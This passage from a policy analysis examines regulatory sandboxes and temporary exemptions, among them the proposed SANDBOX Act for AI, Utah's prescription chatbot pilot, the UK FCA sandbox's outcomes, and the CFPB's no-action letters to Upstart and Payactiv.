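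The formula used earlier for temporary statutes gives a value of about 6.5v for a ten-year waiver and 10v for a permanent exemption. A company with the waiver would get almost two-thirds of the value of a permanent exemption without any change in the law.

A waiver under the SANDBOX Act could last at most ten years. Nabil gives the maximum as twelve, but that is how long the whole programme would run. Only companies whose waivers began in the programme's first two years could therefore count on the full ten. The end date is a safeguard because only Congress could extend it.

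### Does the repeal procedure require evidence?

By about 1 May each year, OSTP would send Congress a "special message" naming rules to repeal or amend. Congress could then approve some or all of the changes through a fast-track procedure. If a committee did not act within ten legislative days, the proposal would leave the committee. The House would debate it for two hours. The Senate could pass it by a simple majority, while most bills there need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster.

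The bill first links this message to the trials. OSTP is to recommend changes to rules "as a result of persons being able to operate safely" without them. If that were the only test, a repeal would need at least some evidence from a waiver.

However, the message must also list any rule that the director thinks Congress should repeal "for any reason", with a "brief rationale". The director could list a rule even if no company had ever operated without it. OSTP must then explain why Congress should repeal or amend every rule that it has waived, and every rule for which an agency has refused a waiver. Read literally, this requires OSTP to argue for changing a rule even if the trial went badly or never took place. The bill doesn't require OSTP to explain why any rule should stay.

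So the procedure does not require evidence from the trial. Congress would have some evidence, because a separate annual report must cover the programme's benefits and harms, the number of consumers affected and the companies' own documents. R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* presents the reports to Congress as a way to evaluate the waivers and inform policy. But the companies would write the accounts behind these reports. The bill requires no comparison with firms that still follow the rule, and Congress could vote before any waiver had ended.

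The French constitutional test described earlier is stricter than the SANDBOX Act, because it requires legislators to define the evaluation before an experiment begins. Under the Act, Congress could repeal a rule without any evaluation. The repeal would apply to everyone, so results from driverless trucks could lead Congress to remove a protection that still made sense for trucks with drivers. Congress could amend the rule instead, but Kraus notes that the bill does not encourage amendment over repeal.

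Nabil has a different objection, that annual messages and votes in Congress are too slow and too political. He would prefer agencies to use trial results to revise their own rules. That would probably produce rules that fit better, although an agency that disliked a result could take years to act on it.

### Arguments for and against the bill

The strongest argument for the bill is that some rules were written without AI in mind and can block a useful test without making anyone safer. For example, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has pointed out that transport regulations often assume a human operator. Kraus accepts that keeping such rules has real drawbacks, but argues that self-driving cars need new standards rather than none.

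Cruz also defends the safeguards in a hearing statement, published by the Senate Commerce Committee as *Sen. Cruz*. He stresses that participants must reduce health and consumer risks and that a sandbox is "NOT a free pass". Most law would still apply, as he says, including negligence and contract law. But a participant could do things for which the government could still fine its competitors, so his claim that "conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI" is wrong for the waived rules. He mentions the two-year waiver but not the four renewals.

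The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of more than 220 groups, including trade unions and environmental organisations, told congressional leaders in a letter that a decade is "far more time than could ever be necessary to pilot a project". The letter overstates the bill's reach when it suggests that OSTP could waive any law, but its objection to the length of the waivers is better founded. Nabil, who works for a free-market group and supports sandboxes, also considers the waivers too long. He cites Allen's finding that most financial sandboxes limit tests to between six months and two years, and proposes one to two years for AI, with a few months' flexibility.

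Other critics expect political favouritism. Goodwin, in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, compares the bill with exemptions the Trump administration has given individual businesses. Officials invited industrial plants to email requests for relief from air pollution standards, and the drug company Pfizer received a temporary exemption from tariffs after agreeing to lower some prices. Goodwin contrasts these exemptions with older laws on waivers from environmental, workplace and railway safety rules, under which agency heads decide and the public can comment.

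The SANDBOX Act is somewhat more open than Goodwin suggests. OSTP would have to publish its criteria for assessing risk and name every recipient in a report to Congress. But the public would have no right to comment on individual applications, and agencies would have to consult only businesses and technical experts. Favouritism would be easiest on appeal, where a White House official decides whether a company has answered the agency's objections. It would be harder at renewal, because the near-automatic renewal that makes the waivers last so long would also make it difficult for a later administration to withhold one from a company it disliked.

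### The bill's prospects in December 2026

By May 2026, the Senate had only referred the bill to Cruz's own committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2750*. Its opponents still took it seriously in September, when Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) criticised it as a mechanism for broad federal deregulation. The bill appears to have made no progress by early December. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Cruz would have to reintroduce it.

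The White House continued to support regulatory sandboxes in its legislative framework of 20 March 2026, which asked Congress to create them (Mondaq's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework*). The main proposals in Congress since then have had other priorities. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). The draft's first part deals with the developers of the most advanced models (Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*).

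Cruz has also been negotiating a different bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of some unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had not published the bill's text by 14 September, so it was unclear whether it would include a sandbox. Its known terms would add duties for developers, almost the opposite of what the SANDBOX Act would do.

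### Utah's prescription chatbot

Utah had experience with sandboxes before it turned to AI. In August 2020, the state's Supreme Court opened one that let firms not owned by lawyers offer services such as completing marriage and immigration forms. Nabil reports that it admitted 31 firms within a year, while several states' financial sandboxes had admitted none by late 2021. He credits its clear eligibility rules, broad access and regular contact with the regulator.

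*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Utah was the first state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. Residents can use the chatbot, Doctronic, to get refills online. The state launched the pilot quietly early in 2026, and by 6 July its medical board wanted it halted.

The pilot depends on a state waiver and on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) not intervening. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah officials waived the state requirements, but they can't waive federal ones. The FDA has only signalled that it does not plan to intervene, without setting an end date or conditions. It could still intervene tomorrow or leave the pilot alone for years, so neither patients nor the company can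 know when the federal part of the exemption will end.

Doctronic also has no clear route to a permanent licence. A lender in a sandbox can apply for the licence that other lenders hold, but the law offers no equivalent for a chatbot that renews prescriptions on its own. When the waiver runs out, the company could stop the service, or end the experiment by putting a doctor in charge of each renewal. Otherwise it would need another waiver or a permanent change in the law. If many patients rely on the chatbot by then, the state will be under pressure to extend the waiver or change the law.

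Whether that would be justified depends on what the pilot measures. Most renewals are routine, and a chatbot may handle them well and save patients a visit. The danger is in the few cases where a doctor would have stopped the prescription after noticing a new symptom or a conflict with another drug. A count of successful refills would not reveal those cases. Utah would need to have doctors independently review a sample of the chatbot's decisions, and to decide in advance how many serious errors would end the pilot.

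The SANDBOX Act would let companies apply jointly for state and federal relief, so Doctronic could seek a time-limited waiver from FDA rules. But OSTP could not waive prohibitions that Congress wrote into statute, so the Act might not remove the federal uncertainty.

### Texas's three-year limit

Texas limits participation in its AI sandbox to 36 months, according to The Verge Today's comparison of it with Cruz's bill. That is longer than most financial sandboxes allow, but by the same formula, a three-year exemption is worth only about 2.7v, compared with 6.5v for the full ten-year federal term.

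A company that wanted to keep its product on sale in Texas would therefore have good reason to start preparing for the ordinary rules by its second year. A company with a federal waiver could wait much longer, since after 36 months it would be only halfway through its first renewal. If a company held both kinds of relief for the same product, the Texas rules would apply again after three years, while the federal rules could stay suspended for up to ten years.

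## The UK financial regulator's sandbox and what happened to its firms

The British sandbox that inspired the American programmes gives firms much less relief than the SANDBOX Act would. A firm that wants to lend money or sell insurance in Britain normally needs authorisation (a licence) from the regulator, the FCA, and joining the sandbox does not remove that requirement. The FCA tells applicants on its *Regulatory Sandbox* page that the sandbox "is not regulatory exempt".

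### Getting in

The FCA has five criteria for entry to the sandbox. A product must belong to, or support, regulated financial services in the UK. It must differ substantially from what other firms already sell and be likely to benefit consumers. The firm must also be ready to test on real customers and have a genuine need for the sandbox. A firm may not meet the last criterion if its own FCA supervisor could answer its questions.

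In its application guide, the FCA also asks what hypothesis the firm will test, what it will compare the results with, how many customers will take part, and how it would wind the test down early. These are good questions for any trial, but they concern the firm's product. The firm does not have to test whether the FCA's rules are necessary, so a successful test is weak evidence for repealing a rule.

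### A licence with limits

Most sandbox firms have needed authorisation for their tests, and many of the others already had it. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the tool it used most in the first year was restricted authorisation, a licence to carry out regulated activities only on the scale the test requires. The firm must meet the same basic requirements as any other applicant, including competence and financial viability, but the FCA assesses these in proportion to the test. *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), the FCA's review of its innovation services, explains that the limits are legally binding and can cover the number or type of customers.

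The FCA can also waive or modify its own rules for the test, but not national or international law. If neither a waiver nor formal guidance is possible, it can promise in a letter not to take disciplinary action. The letter lasts only as long as the test and does not reduce what the firm owes its customers. Firms in the sandbox therefore mostly operate under a restricted version of the ordinary licence, although writers often cite the sandbox as the standard example of a waiver. Many programmes that copied the name instead suspend the licence requirement or the rule itself.

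The licence conditions kept some firms from testing as they had planned. Several start-ups wanted to underwrite insurance, paying claims out of their own funds, but could not meet the initial requirements for insurers. The FCA suggested that they sell policies as intermediaries and leave the underwriting to an established insurer. A programme built on exemptions might have let them underwrite anyway, with customers bearing the risk that the start-up could not pay.

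Every firm must have a plan for ending the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. The FCA adds safeguards to suit the product. One firm promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days or lend them 95 per cent of the value without interest, and the FCA required it to hold extra capital in case it had to make the loans. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee full refunds of lost funds. In a test of automated financial advice, customers received their report immediately but were told not to act on it until a qualified adviser had checked it.

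That last safeguard would suit many AI products. In 2025, 31 per cent of applications to the sandbox and a related advice service involved AI, according to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*.

### How a test ends

According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, a test normally lasts around six months. The firm then has three months to submit a final report on the results. If it has restricted authorisation and wants to expand, it must apply to have the limits removed. Otherwise it can close the product down, as one early firm did when too few customers signed up.

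Laka, a bicycle insurer, went through the whole sandbox process and is a clear case of conversion. Its customers paid at the end of each month, at a price that depended on the group's claims. The FCA gave Laka an informal view on which rules applied, then a restricted authorisation. For the test, Laka capped the monthly premium so that customers knew the most they could owe. It now operates without restrictions and on a larger scale.

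The sandbox's limits give firms a reason to seek full authorisation. A firm with a cap on its customers cannot grow beyond it unless it asks the FCA to lift the cap and the FCA agrees. Google, by contrast, could offer Gemini 2.5 Pro to hundreds of millions of people while it was still "experimental", so the label barely restricted the company.

Tests usually last six months but can run longer. When the FCA reviewed ten years of its innovation services, Lloyds Bank had early results and feedback on a digital investment service but was still testing it. Some firms have also taken part more than once. Nivaura, which automates the issuing of bonds, was in the first two cohorts (groups of firms admitted together). Amplifi, which uses AI to simplify financial documents, tested in 2022–23 and was admitted again in 2026. A second stay resembles a renewal, except that the firm must apply again, and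 the FCA warns that earlier acceptance does not guarantee another place.

Some firms that used the sandbox wanted more clarity about the point of exit, according to a survey described in Deloitte's *FCA's regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms* (2018).

### How many firms reached the market?

The FCA received 69 applications for the first cohort, in 2016, and accepted 24. By October 2017, 18 of the accepted firms (75 per cent) had completed their tests, and about 90 per cent of those, or roughly 16, were "continuing toward a wider market launch". That is two-thirds of the firms accepted and less than a quarter of those that applied. The six firms that had not completed their tests had not necessarily failed, as Ellis reported in *FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox* that six of the 24 would start testing with the second cohort.

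The table combines the FCA's 2017 and 2019 reviews with its later figures. The last column comes from the FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026).

| | First two cohorts, to October 2017 | First five cohorts, to April 2019 | From the start to December 2023 | Year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 146 | 376 | 629 | 142 |
| Accepted | 50 | 135 | 172 | 14 |
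| Tested, testing or preparing to test | 41 | 110 | Total not found | Total not found |
| Completed a test | 18 in the first cohort | 47 | Total not found | Total not found |
| Continued with the product afterwards | About 16 in the first cohort | About 42 | Total not found | Total not found |

By March 2026, the FCA had received at least 823 applications and accepted at least 202, or about one in four. In 2019 the FCA reported 135 acceptances in the first five cohorts, but its 2026 figures for the same cohorts add up to 131.

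Nine of the 50 firms accepted into the first two cohorts never tested anything, some because they could not secure a partner. Banks also refused accounts to several firms, which stopped some from testing as planned. For certain sectors, the FCA's ten-year review gave the share of accepted firms that had tested. Most of these shares were lower than in the early cohorts: 67 per cent in financial inclusion, 60 per cent in compliance technology, 44 per cent in wholesale finance, 36 per cent in retail lending and 25 per cent in fund tokenisation (recording shares in a fund on a digital ledger).

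It is easy to confuse the number of firms accepted into the sandbox with the number that tested in it. ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes* lists 166 firms as having "tested" in the first seven cohorts, but 166 is the number the FCA accepted.

About a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort made major changes to their business model before a wider launch, which suggests the tests taught them something. The FCA's later figures cover applications and acceptances but give no total for launches, so the best evidence on how many tested firms go on to launch is now more than seven years old.

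### The evidence on funding

The best-known study of the sandbox, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), measures how much money its firms raised. Because firms entered at different times, the study compares those that had joined with those that joined later. Both groups eventually passed the FCA's selection, so the comparison is fairer than one with rejected applicants. The 2020 working paper, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, also used a large group of similar firms that never joined.

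In VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, the researchers report that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital, or roughly $700,000, over the eight quarters after entry. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose from 6.1 to 9.2 per cent. The FCA correctly describes this as a 50 per cent increase, but more than nine in ten firms still raised nothing in a typical quarter. If the quarters were independent, a firm's chance of raising money at least once in two years would rise from about 40 to 54 per cent.

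Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox works by reducing investors' uncertainty and the cost of dealing with regulation. The effect was stronger for small and young firms, which investors know least about. More of the money also came from new and foreign investors. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law benefited less, presumably because they needed less help with the rules.

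Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reached a different conclusion. They matched each sandbox start-up with an outside company from the same industry and founding year. The sandbox firms did better than the outsiders, but they did no better after entering than before. This suggests that the FCA chose firms that were already strong.

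Neither study is conclusive. Hellmann and colleagues had only 38 sandbox firms in their funding comparison, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Cornelli and colleagues compared firms by when they entered the sandbox, but entry times are not random. The FCA admits firms when they are ready to test with customers, which may also be when they are ready to approach investors.

Even a real effect on funding would not show that customers were safe, since a lender with hidden charges could be profitable and still be bad for them. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to evaluate the sandbox's effects on consumers or financial stability.

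### Survival, enforcement and harm

The FCA's own survival figures have the same selection problem. About two years after the first cohort, 76 per cent of its firms were still active in the UK, compared with 57 per cent of the applicants the FCA had rejected. But the FCA prefers firms with a developed plan and enough money to complete a test, and such firms would probably survive longer anyway. With their better comparison, Cornelli and colleagues also found a positive effect on survival.

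No published figures seem to show how often former sandbox firms later faced enforcement action, or how many of their customers complained or lost money. In its 2019 review, the FCA wrote that it "may monitor" complaints, breaches of its conduct rules and business failures among the firms it had supported, but it does not appear to have published any results. It publishes the names of the firms it accepts, so it could compare their later records with those of similar firms that never joined.

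The FCA reported in 2017 that every test had followed its standard safeguards. This shows that firms complied, but not that customers were unharmed. There is some evidence that individual tests benefited customers. In one, HSBC and a start-up called Pariti tried automatic savings rules, and customers who used them saved about 20 per cent more than similar customers outside the trial.

The lack of data on harm is less worrying because the firms were not exempt from licensing. The cap on customers limits the damage during a test, and the ordinary rules apply in full once the FCA lifts the cap. It remains unknown whether the sandbox leads the FCA to license firms it would otherwise have refused.

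### Endorsement and closeness to firms

Critics object that a place in the sandbox looks like official approval. Deloitte (2018) reports that increased credibility in the market was one of the main reasons firms gave for applying. A start-up could also exaggerate what its place means, as one American sandbox firm did.

The FCA replies that it does not "pick winners", and it counts a request for "endorsement" or "kite-marking" against an applicant. That may keep out firms that openly ask for approval, but it doesn't change how investors and customers see the firms it accepts. In 2017 the FCA listed reassurance to investors among the sandbox's benefits. If it counts that reassurance as a success, it can hardly deny that acceptance works as a form of endorsement.

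Allen's concern that regulators become cheerleaders for the firms they nurture is harder to assess. Each sandbox firm has a dedicated case officer, and the FCA measures its success partly by the money these firms raise. Its ten-year review also listed awards that firms had won. These are reasons for suspicion, but there seems to be no study of whether the FCA treats former sandbox firms more leniently. Firms do have to apply separately to the FCA's authorisations department, where other officials can refuse them.

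The sandbox may also give its firms an advantage over competitors. The best evidence against this comes from Hellmann and colleagues, who found that after a start-up joined the sandbox, more start-ups entered the same industry and raised more money. Competitors may have learned from the sandbox firm what the FCA would accept.

### From cohorts to year-round entry

Until August 2021, the FCA admitted firms in cohorts, with two six-month test periods planned each year. A firm that missed the deadline had to wait for the next cohort. Firms can now apply at any time, a change that an independent review of British financial technology had recommended. King's *FCA opens up regulatory sandbox* reports the FCA's explanation that cohorts had suited an experimental scheme but the sandbox had matured.

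Year-round entry changed when firms could start, but not how they had to finish.

The FCA now accepts fewer firms into the sandbox. It took 166 in seven cohorts over about five years, or about 33 a year, but 16 in the year to March 2025 and 14 in the next. Applications nearly tripled between those two years, from 52 to 142, so the acceptance rate fell to 10 per cent. The FCA's *Theme 4* attributes the fall to the number of applications and to firms using other kinds of support, so year-round entry is probably not the main cause. The FCA also gives priority to firms that can apply for authorisation within three months. Stricter selection may make each test more likely to end in conversion, but it also makes the firms' later success weaker evidence that the sandbox helped them.

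The change made research harder because firms that start at different times with unrelated products are difficult to compare. In 2026 the FCA planned to use more cohorts again, alongside year-round entry, to gather comparable evidence on how its policy proposals work in practice. It has begun with firms testing stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, before new rules for cryptoassets take effect.

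## Financial exemptions that ended early or were extended

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance law, set up a programme of "no-action letters", similar to the FCA's letters to sandbox firms. Each letter told a firm that the Bureau did not intend to act against a particular product under a particular law. The first went to Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess loan applicants (Assas, *Fintech Legal Report*, 2022). The Bureau also gave Payactiv, which pays workers some of their wages before payday, a stronger kind of relief called a sandbox approval.

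Both firms gave up their exemptions early, in June 2022. They wanted to change their products and preferred following the ordinary rules to waiting for the Bureau to review the changes.

### What the Bureau promised Upstart

Upstart supplies banks with a lending model that considers information lenders traditionally ignored, such as where an applicant went to university. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex. Under the federal rules of the time, a lender could break the Act unintentionally if a neutral-looking criterion put one group at a disadvantage and the lender could not justify using it. Lawyers call this "disparate impact". According to Mondaq, Upstart told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that it could not be certain how much analysis would be enough to rule out disparate impact.

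In its letter of 14 September 2017, the CFPB (2017) wrote that its staff had "no present intention" of recommending action against Upstart's model under the Act. The letter covered only the model that Upstart had described in its request and in a confidential compliance plan. Staff could revoke the letter at any time and for any reason, including a change to a material feature of the product. The CFPB stated expressly that the letter was not a waiver, and the letter did not bind courts or other agencies. The Act therefore applied to Upstart throughout, and a rejected applicant could still sue.

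The CFPB's no-action letter to Upstart was to expire after three years, although Upstart could apply to renew it. In return for the letter, Upstart had to report regularly on its lending and compliance. The CFPB (2017) hoped to learn from these reports how unconventional data affects lending decisions.

On 30 November 2020, the Bureau gave Upstart a second letter, this time for 36 months, with more detailed conditions. According to Mondaq, the main ones required Upstart to test the model periodically for adverse effects on particular groups and for accuracy in each group, to look for less discriminatory models that would still meet its business needs, and to compare its model's effect on access to credit with that of other models.

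Upstart's shares began trading on Nasdaq sixteen days after the second letter. In 2021, its partner banks made 1.3 million loans through the platform, worth $11.8 billion. The Bureau later complained that Upstart had become a market leader after getting the first letter, even though other companies had similar models. The timing suggests that the letter helped, but the Bureau offered no comparison that would separate the letter's effect from that of the product's quality.

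### How Upstart's letter ended

The second letter required Upstart to notify the Bureau before significantly changing its model for approving and pricing loans. On 13 April 2022, Upstart told the Bureau that it would add many new variables to the model. The Bureau asked for more time to study them. Upstart then applied to shorten the letter's term to 18 months, which would move its expiry from November 2023 to 30 May 2022. Consumer Finance Monitor (2022) reports that the Bureau treated this as a request to terminate the letter and terminated it on 8 June.

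Upstart (2022) explained that it needed to keep its models accurate "during a period of significant economic change". That is a good reason for a lender to want to update its models quickly. If defaults rise, a model that still relies on last year's patterns will approve loans that people cannot repay, harming both them and the bank. Upstart also mentioned the changing priorities of the Bureau, which had announced in May that it was replacing the office that ran the no-action programme.

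The CFPB (2022) described the termination neutrally, as a step that let Upstart change its model without the Bureau's review and approval. Its account was harsher by January 2025, when its *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025) described "bait-and-switch negotiation tactics", in which firms agreed to terms and then materially changed their products.

According to the Bureau's own chronology, Upstart gave notice before changing the model, as the letter required, and gave up its protection when the review took too long. This wasn't a bait and switch, which would have meant changing the model while keeping the letter. The Bureau's better complaint was that it had spent public money assessing a model that Upstart was about to replace.

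### Approving one version of a system that keeps changing

A no-action letter describes a product on one date, but a machine-learning model may be different a month later. The Bureau tried three versions of a clause to deal with this. Under the 2017 version, staff could revoke a letter if the product changed materially. The 2020 version required the company to give notice before a significant change. Under the 2025 policy, a material change would cancel a letter automatically unless the Bureau had approved a modification. The Bureau expected to decide on modifications within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

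Each version keeps the Bureau from seeming to have approved something it has never examined, but none makes the examination faster. Suppose a lender updates its model every month and the Bureau reviews the updates one at a time, taking 60 days for each. Over a two-year letter, the Bureau will finish reviewing only 12 of the lender's 24 updates. The lender can keep using the old model, combine its changes into a few large revisions, or give up the letter, as Upstart did. A 30-day review would just about keep pace, but the Bureau itself decided when an application was complete and the 30 days could begin.

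A review requirement can also leave a company worse off with an exemption than without one. This could happen to Upstart if the letter removes some of its legal risk but forces it to lend for months with an outdated model. A company in that position will ask to end the exemption early, even if it could have renewed it. Strict review can therefore end an exemption without any action by the regulator, but the first companies to leave will be those whose products change fastest, and these may be the ones the regulator most wants to watch.

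Exempting small changes from review would save time, but small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a lender may make any update that moves a group's approval rate by less than one percentage point from the previous version. Twelve updates of 0.9 points in the same direction would move the rate by almost 11 points in a year, and none of them would need approval. Comparing each new version with the one the regulator originally examined would prevent this. The 2025 policy did not define a material change, so a company would have had to guess which changes counted. The EU AI Act has the same weakness in its exemption for older high-risk systems, which ends only when the design changes "significantly".

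The regulator could instead approve a set of tests and allow any version that passes them. The second Upstart letter already required tests for adverse effects and accuracy by group, which are much of what this approach needs. If the Bureau had also set limits for the results, Upstart could have tested the new variables in April 2022, sent in the figures and started using the variables in May.

That depends on agreement about what counts as a pass, which was hard to reach in Upstart's case. Around the time of the share sale, several non-profit organisations raised concerns about Upstart's use of applicants' education, and the company agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The monitor found that the model caused "statistically and practically significant" disadvantages for Black applicants in loan approvals. Such a disparity may be legal if the lender can justify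 it. Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how to assess compliance with the Act, and the monitor ended the arrangement.

After almost five years of special treatment and a separate outside inquiry, there was still no agreed way to tell whether Upstart's model was lawful. The letter's terms did not require a final assessment, so the Bureau did not have to settle the question when the letter ended. Upstart was then in the same position as any other lender, and agencies would examine its compliance only if they chose to.

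The problem is greater for developers of language models. Google released four versions of its Flash model between 19 May and 2 September 2026. A regulator that took four months to approve the first would have finished after the fourth was released.

### Payactiv's approval and its advertising

Payactiv offers "earned wage access". An employee who has worked two weeks of a monthly pay period can immediately draw some of the wages they have earned, and Payactiv recovers the money from their next paycheck. If this counts as a loan, Payactiv must disclose its costs under the Truth in Lending Act.

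In November 2020, the Bureau issued an advisory opinion that certain employer-backed schemes were not credit if employees paid nothing for them. It invited schemes that charged fees to apply to its sandbox. Payactiv, which charged a dollar a day, received an approval on 30 December 2020. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Issues an Approval Order to Facilitate Employee Access* (2020) describes a two-year "safe harbor" from liability under the Act, as long as the company followed the order in good faith. The Bureau told Payactiv that its product complied with the law, which went further than the letter to Upstart, where the Bureau had promised only that it would not act.

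In October 2021, 96 organisations and individuals sent the Bureau a letter that criticised both the advisory opinion and Payactiv's order and asked it to regulate earned wage access as credit (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2022).

The CFPB (2022) ended Payactiv's approval on 30 June 2022, six months before it would have expired, at the company's request. Payactiv had told the CFPB on 21 June that it planned fee changes that the approval did not cover. It could have applied for a modification, but asked for termination so that it could make the changes quickly. On 3 June, the CFPB had warned Payactiv that it was considering ending the approval because the company's public statements wrongly suggested an endorsement. American Banker's *CFPB terminates Payactiv's sandbox approval order* (2022) attributes the termination to this disagreement, which is not the basis given in the order.

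The dispute over advertising may still have influenced Payactiv, since the approval was worth less once the Bureau was threatening to withdraw it. But the Bureau never decided whether the statements justified termination. Its 2025 policy mentions the Bureau's warning and Payactiv's request but omits the change in fees, which makes the case look more like a punishment than it was.

The Bureau was also partly responsible for the confusion, because it had published its finding that Payactiv's product was lawful and called it an approval. A customer who read that the product was "approved" would have been right that it was lawful, but might also have concluded that the Bureau thought it a good deal, which the Bureau had never assessed. In 2025 the Bureau decided to ban recipients from advertising a letter or approval at all. Journalists and investors could have spread the news anyway, since the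 Bureau would still have published every letter and approval on its website.

The Bureau let the policies behind its special programmes expire on 30 September 2022. It had concluded that they did not encourage innovation that helped consumers and were not transparent enough. Upstart and Payactiv made up more than 20 per cent of the firms in the programmes, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB's Innovation Sandbox Too Slow for Fast-Moving Startups* (2022), so there were fewer than ten participants. ICBA (2022), a trade association for community banks, had supported the policies as a framework for innovation.

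### Stricter rules that lasted four months

The Bureau reopened both programmes on 10 January 2025 with conditions drawn from these two cases. It would not grant relief to only one firm, and would invite an applicant's competitors to apply too. It would publish each application for 60 days of comment. An applicant had to show that its product addressed an unmet consumer need. Companies that had faced enforcement action under consumer finance law in the previous five years could not apply.

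The CFPB's *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) set relief at two years and explained when the Bureau would extend an approval. A company had to apply at least 90 days before expiry, and the Bureau would give particular weight to data showing that the product benefited consumers and caused no unexpected harm. To supply that data, the company had to report on matters such as complaints and default rates. Under the proposed SANDBOX Act, by contrast, the White House would have to renew a waiver unless it found a reason not to.

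Under the policy, the Bureau could grant a longer extension if it was considering amending the rule in question. The extension could last until the Bureau had decided, and in the meantime it would look for ways to give other companies similar relief. If it dropped the amendment, it would set a date for the extension to end. Pending reform is a common excuse for renewing exemptions, and the policy addressed this by making the relief depend on whether the reform was still being considered.

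The policy still had gaps. It set no limit on how many extensions a company could have, and the first would normally last at least as long as the original term. When the Bureau ended an approval early, it could allow up to six months for winding down the product, unless the product was injuring consumers. The policy had no similar procedure for approvals that expired after two years.

On 12 May 2025, the Bureau withdrew both policies along with 65 other guidance documents. It had reopened the programmes only four months earlier, which was too little time for them to work, since the public comment period alone would have taken up half of it. Acting director Russell Vought explained in the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the Bureau would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. That reason fits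 these two policies poorly, since companies used them voluntarily to obtain relief. However, the withdrawal was a blanket measure, and the Bureau described it as "not necessarily final".

In the same notice, the Bureau announced that it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require. For a company worried about federal action, this may be more useful than a no-action letter because it covers everyone, requires no application or report to the regulator, and has no end date. But it is less secure, because a new director could resume enforcement at any time and state attorneys general can bring their own cases. The FDA's informal tolerance of Utah's prescription chatbot has similar benefits and risks.

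### Relief for everyone, without the trial's results

Since then the Bureau has changed the general position on both of the legal questions that brought Upstart and Payactiv to it.

In December 2025, it issued a new advisory opinion on earned wage access. According to the CFPB's *Truth in Lending (Regulation Z); Non-application to Earned Wage Access Products* (2025), a scheme is not credit if it meets four conditions:

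- The worker draws no more than the wages already earned, as shown by payroll data.
- The provider recovers the money through the employer's payroll process.
- The provider has no claim against the worker if the pay packet is too small, and does not pursue or report a debt.
- The provider does not assess the worker's credit risk.

The list drops the 2020 opinion's requirement that the scheme be free. A provider that charges a fee can therefore rely on the new opinion without individual approval, so the whole industry now has the kind of relief that only Payactiv had before.

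This comes close to permanent adoption, but the Bureau changed only its interpretation of the law, and such interpretations have not lasted long. In 2024 it proposed treating all earned wage access as credit. In January 2025 it rescinded the 2020 opinion without adopting that proposal, and in May 2025 it withdrew both the opinion and the rescission.

Payactiv's 18 months in the sandbox contributed little to the argument in the Bureau's opinion, which mentions the company's approval in a footnote about the history. The Bureau's main reason is that a worker who draws earned wages owes no debt, as a 1968 law dictionary defined the word. It also cites the growth of employer-backed schemes from $3.2 billion in 2018 to $22.8 billion in 2022, but those figures describe the whole market. Whether an advance on wages is a "debt" is mostly a question of legal interpretation, and serving more customers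 could not have answered it. Like most of the sandbox questions in the research Allen cites, it needed no live test.

Upstart's question did need evidence, because only data can show whether a model disadvantages a group. The Bureau has now removed the question with a rule of 22 April 2026, which states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, according to the CFPB's *Regulations and policy* page. The rule took effect on 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes it as one of the Trump administration's moves to curb the supervision of fair lending, which suggests that it resulted more from a change of government than from anything the Bureau learned from Upstart.

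Opponents have challenged the rule in court. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule remains in force while the parties file arguments into January 2027, as Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports. If the rule survives, lenders will no longer risk federal liability for a model like the one the monitor examined, provided they did not intend to discriminate.

### Which endings the original terms foresaw

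| Exemption | Ending foreseen in its terms | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstart's first letter (2017) | Expiry after three years, renewal on application, or revocation | Second letter in November 2020 | Renewal |
| Upstart's second letter (2020) | Expiry after 36 months | Upstart gave it up after 18 months; a 2026 rule later removed the legal risk for all lenders | Early expiry |
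| Payactiv's approval (2020) | Expiry after two years | Payactiv gave it up after 18 months; a 2025 opinion later gave similar relief to all qualifying schemes | Early expiry, then close to permanent adoption |

The last column does not include conversion. Firms with restricted licences must pass an official check before they can grow beyond the FCA's sandbox, but Upstart and Payactiv faced no equivalent check. They could keep selling their products the day after their exemptions ended, and it was up to the Bureau to find out whether they complied.

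## Emergency use authorizations for Covid-19 drugs, vaccines and tests

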